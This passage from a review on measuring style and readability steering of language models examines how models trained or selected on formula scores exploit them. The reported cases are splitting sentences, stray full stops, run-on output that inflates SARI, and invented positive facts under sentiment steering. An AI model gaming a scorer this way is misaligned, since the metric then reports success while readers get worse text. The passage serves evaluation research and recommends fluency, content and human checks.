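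Suppose a user asks for a change of 0.4 in difficulty. A model's rewrites change the actual difficulty by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula's error has a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. The measured and actual changes correlate at 0.71 across all rewrites. The developer samples many rewrites and keeps one with a measured change of 0.4. Rewrites that reach 0.4 tend to have errors that inflate the measured change. If the actual changes and the errors are normally distributed, the expected actual change is 0.2 + ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.3. The developer would report a miscalibration of 0, when the figure based on the expected actual change is (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.25.

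Training can widen this gap. Sampling only selects among texts the model would have written anyway, whereas training makes high-scoring texts more common and then samples from the changed model. If splitting sentences changes the grade more easily than explaining the ideas does, the model may learn to split sentences everywhere. The error then no longer averages 0, and an average error of 0.4 would satisfy every such request without changing the difficulty.

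### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

Chang and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 3.1 8B. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. On the four-axis test, the best of four had a median steering error of 0.404, slightly better than a single attempt by GPT-4.1 (0.429). Median orthogonality was 0.673, compared with 0.718 for the best single-attempt model. Each further doubling of N, up to 128, lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031. The researchers conclude that the model can produce rewrites closer to the goal but rarely does.

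The reinforcement learning experiment used the simpler test with two axes and one requested change. The model wrote 64 rewrites for each training request. Training kept the eight with the lowest steering error and the eight with the highest, then made the low-error rewrites more probable and the high-error ones less so. The reward depended only on steering error, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The table shows average results on 1,024 requests about new source texts.

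| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on steering error cut that error by 60%, and the improvement came from lower miscalibration. Orthogonality did not improve. Its rise from 0.147 to 0.160 is about as large as the standard error, so it is best treated as no change. The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its results table lists that figure for best-of-128 sampling.

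The untrained model's orthogonality looks better than it should because each of its 135 unchanged copies (13% of the outputs) counts as a perfect 0. Without them, its average rises from 0.147 to 0.169 (0.147 × 1,024 ÷ 889), slightly worse than the trained model's 0.160. The trained model stopped copying and edited more heavily, and average BLEU overlap with the source fell from 0.864 to 0.529, where 1 means identical.

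Training on orthogonality alone made the model worse at reaching the goal. Its miscalibration averaged 1.463, whereas copying every text unchanged would have given 1. On many requests it must have moved away from the goal or overshot it by more than the requested change. The reward did not discourage these failures because orthogonality does not measure either one.

Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both difficulty and formality, which the training had not included. Before training, mean orthogonality was 0.216 when the two had to move in the same direction and 0.330 when they had to move in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The researchers interpret the smaller gap as better independent control of the axes, but about 90% of the change came from worse results on same-direction requests. Copying would have made the earlier averages look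 better, so some of that worsening may have occurred because the model stopped copying. Because the requests mentioned both axes, these figures measure how far the model changed the two in the wrong proportions, not the size of its side effects.

### Better rewriting or a better fit to the formulas

The test used new texts but the same scorers as the training, so the lower steering error can't show whether readers would notice the requested changes. The comparison with an LLM judge can't show this either, because it used only rewrites produced before training.

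In the first of two published examples, the models were asked to make a news article about a talent show much more informal. The untrained model copied the article. The trained model's version begins "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now", which most readers would call informal. The Heylighen-Dewaele index fell from 56.7 to 39.4, and about half of the fall came from extra adverbs and interjections.

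The filler words also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6. This accounts for all of the remaining steering error. But readers probably would not find the chatty version almost three grades harder, so the scores may understate the model's success here.

The second example, the trained model's version of the Reddit post about a farewell party, has a slightly lower grade than the original. Its words average 1.4 syllables instead of 1.1, which adds about 3.5 grades, but its sentences average 12.5 words instead of 22.5, which subtracts 3.9.

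In the new version, "we've seen each other a lot" became "we had numerous opportunities to interact". In the Navy experiments, shorter sentences had no significant effect on comprehension, but simpler words sometimes helped. Readers may therefore find the new version harder than the original despite its lower grade. The researchers chose both this example and the talent show example because they changed unusually much, so neither is typical.

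Human ratings could test more directly whether a readability grade still tracks ease of reading after a model is trained on it. Without seeing the grades, people would compare each source with rewrites from before and after training. An evaluator would then match rewrites whose grades had changed by the same amount. If a two-grade drop came with a 0.6-point improvement in rated ease before training but only 0.2 points afterwards, the model would have learned largely to fit the formula. Equal improvements would mean that the grade still tracked ease as well as it did before training. Including the best-of-128 outputs would show whether selection alone weakens the score.

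### Simplifiers trained on readability scores

In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-2 model to simplify news paragraphs, with the Flesch-Kincaid grade as one part of the reward. They set a target grade instead of rewarding the lowest possible one. A paragraph at grade 10, for example, was supposed to drop by 3.1 grades. Another part of the reward favoured replacing rare words with more common ones. The total reward was the product of scores for simplicity, fluency and content, so a good grade couldn't make up for a fluency score of 0.

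The researchers then removed one part at a time. Without the fluency score, the model's version of a story about a Mars rover began "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". Training had produced the same scattered full stops that Tanprasert and Kauchak inserted mechanically. Without the content score, the model left out facts, such as the name of the planet.

Laban and colleagues warn that a model trained to raise a fixed fluency score can exploit flaws in the score, for example by altering capitalisation. They therefore added a classifier that they kept retraining to distinguish the model's paragraphs from human ones. They also set the whole reward to 0 if the output was much shorter or longer than the source, or if it introduced a new name.

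The full model lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of every test paragraph, while human editors did so for 87%. On the Lexile measure, which was not part of the reward, the model improved 72% of the paragraphs and the editors 79%. This could reflect overfitting to the grade, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because one version of ACCESS, a simplifier trained without this reward, had an equally large gap between the two measures (93% and 64%). Lexile scores may be harder to improve, and the full model's 72% was the highest of any automatic system in the test.

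Laban and colleagues also had crowd workers read short news articles and answer questions about them, resubmitting until every answer was correct. Workers took 174 seconds on average with the original articles and 143 seconds with the trained model's versions, without needing more attempts. ACCESS had lowered the grade of at least 86% of the test paragraphs, but workers took 189 seconds with its versions, which was not significantly different from the time for the originals.

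The trained model's versions were also 13% shorter. If completion time were proportional to length, this would explain about 23 of the 31 seconds saved. That is probably an overestimate, since length and completion time correlated at only 0.09. The study is good evidence that a model trained partly on the Flesch-Kincaid grade can produce useful text. It doesn't show how much the grade contributed, because the reward had so many other parts.

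In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakova and Sorokin (2026) relied more heavily on a single scorer. They trained a model to rewrite Russian texts for language learners at levels A1 (beginner), A2 and B1. They used a trained regressor to estimate the level of each candidate rewrite, and its scores to choose which candidates the model should prefer. They then evaluated the finished model with the same regressor.

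By that measure, the share of A1 rewrites at the right level rose from 9% to 100% for science texts and from 57% to 100% for educational texts. Human raters gave the A1 rewrites average scores of 3.1 to 3.3 out of 5 for fluency and 3.5 for preserving the content, compared with 4.3 to 4.9 at the other levels. One source text was about how expensive land had led to densely built apartment houses with dark courtyards. Its A1 version begins, in translation, "The city is expensive. The houses are close together."

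An annotator who checked the grammar placed 45 of 60 rewrites at the requested level. The A1 science texts were on average 0.6 levels too hard, although the regressor had put all of them at A1. The sample was small, and only one annotator judged this question. The study has no human ratings of the untrained model, so the poor fluency could come from the difficulty of writing at A1 as well as from the training. Mustakova and Sorokin warn that some of the measured improvement may be adaptation to the scorer.

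Other recent projects penalize shortcuts directly. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, based their reward on SARI, which compares a simplification with its source and a human reference. Their model often failed to stop writing, and the extra text tended to raise its SARI score by making matches with the reference more likely. They added penalties for excess length and for copying the source, and the share of outputs that triggered the length penalty fell from almost 50% to 5% or less. The study reports no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether readers found the outputs simpler.

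Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, combine a reward for vocabulary at the learner's level with rewards for meaning and coherence. They penalize the model for keeping difficult words from the source, and they prompt their LLM judge to penalize repetitive, template-like phrasing. They sensibly evaluate coherence after training with two judges that did not supply the training reward, though different judges may still share some biases.

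### Toxicity scores after detoxification

Developers have long used toxicity classifiers both to reduce toxic output and to measure the result. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues filtered a model's training data, filtered its outputs and steered its activations. They gave each version toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. For 87% of these prompts, the classifier rated at least one of the original model's continuations as toxic. The best combination of methods reduced this to 8%.

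Optimizing the score also lowered human ratings of toxicity, and methods with lower automatic scores generally had lower human ratings. But after strong detoxification, raters often disagreed with the high automatic scores that remained.

This can happen even if the classifier is as accurate as before. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and the classifier flags 90% of the toxic texts and 5% of the others. It flags 90 toxic and 45 harmless texts, so two thirds of its flags are correct. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic texts, it flags 9 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct. Lowering the score further would then mostly remove harmless texts. The same could happen to a formality classifier once a model writes formally nearly all the time.

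In the experiments by Welbl and colleagues, detoxification also made the model worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. Toxicity classifiers often mistakenly give such text high scores. The toxicity score couldn't reveal this loss because it measures only the text a model produces, not what it has become less able to write.

For a human evaluation in *Whispering Experts* (2024), annotators compared continuations from seven models with and without an intervention on the models' activations. Coherence dropped more often in the cases where the intervention had reduced toxicity. An evaluator who looked only at toxicity would have counted all of those cases as successes.

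### Readability and sentiment scores on degraded text

Strong steering can cause similar problems without any training on a score. The next table shows how readability steering affected summaries in Braun and colleagues' experiments. Positive strengths push the model towards simpler language. GPT-5-mini rated the first three attributes from 0 to 1. A higher score from the trained readability model means easier text.

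| Steering strength | Faithfulness to source | Fluency | Simplicity | Trained readability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 | −0.8 |

The readability model gave its best score at steering strength 2, where fluency had fallen by more than half. An evaluator who chose the strength by that score alone would pick a setting that produces badly damaged text. Strength 1 achieved nearly all of the gain in readability with little loss of fluency or faithfulness.

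Readability measures also begin to contradict one another as the text breaks down. When Braun and colleagues raised the steering strength from 1 to 2 in a small Llama model, one trained scorer rated the summaries slightly easier to read and another rated them 0.9 school grades harder. Neither result means much, because developers don't train or validate readability scorers on text like this.

At high steering strengths, models often repeat a few words, and readability formulas give such text arbitrary scores. If a model writes "and" 100 times without a full stop, the Flesch-Kincaid grade is 35.2. With a full stop after every "and", it is −3.4. Surprisal would rate the version without full stops as extremely easy to read, because a language model soon predicts each repetition.

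Strong steering can also make a model invent facts that fit the requested attribute. One article described criticism of the airline Finnair after a passenger jet crashed in Ukraine. In a summary steered towards positive sentiment, the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". A sentiment classifier can correctly rate this sentence as positive but can't detect that the praise is false.

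Braun and colleagues counted contradictions of the source in 25 summaries per setting. For the smallest Llama model, steering towards positive sentiment raised the count from 4 to 9, and steering towards negative sentiment raised it to 10. Steering towards simpler language raised it to 5, and towards more complex language to 7. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the count rose from 1 to 4 with positive steering and to 3 with negative steering. The samples are too small for a precise comparison, but they suggest that steering is more likely to introduce invented facts when it changes what a text conveys as well as its style.

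### Fluency and content checks

A score on one attribute can't distinguish a good rewrite from a broken or false one, so an evaluator has to check fluency and content separately. Averaging these checks with the target score would let a large gain in readability hide a loss of meaning. It is safer to set a minimum for each check, report how many outputs fail, and compare target scores only alongside that failure rate, because a method that ruins half of its outputs could still score very well on the other half.

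The checks also need to detect the likely failures. Chang and colleagues screened out unrelated rewrites with an LLM judge that tested only whether two texts could describe the same event or be versions of the same text. The false summary about Finnair could pass that test. A stricter check would compare individual facts, such as who criticized whom.

Fluency measures have their own biases. Braun and colleagues measure repetition by dividing the number of distinct word pairs in a text by the total number of pairs. "And and and and" has three pairs, all identical, so it scores 0.33. The measure catches repetitive loops, but it also gives lower scores to legitimately simplified text, because simple prose reuses words more often. Human raters can tell the two apart, so even a small sample of their ratings at each steering strength would show where the measure becomes too strict or too lenient.

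A copy of a well-written source passes both fluency and content checks, so an evaluator also has to report miscalibration and the share of outputs that are unchanged or nearly unchanged.
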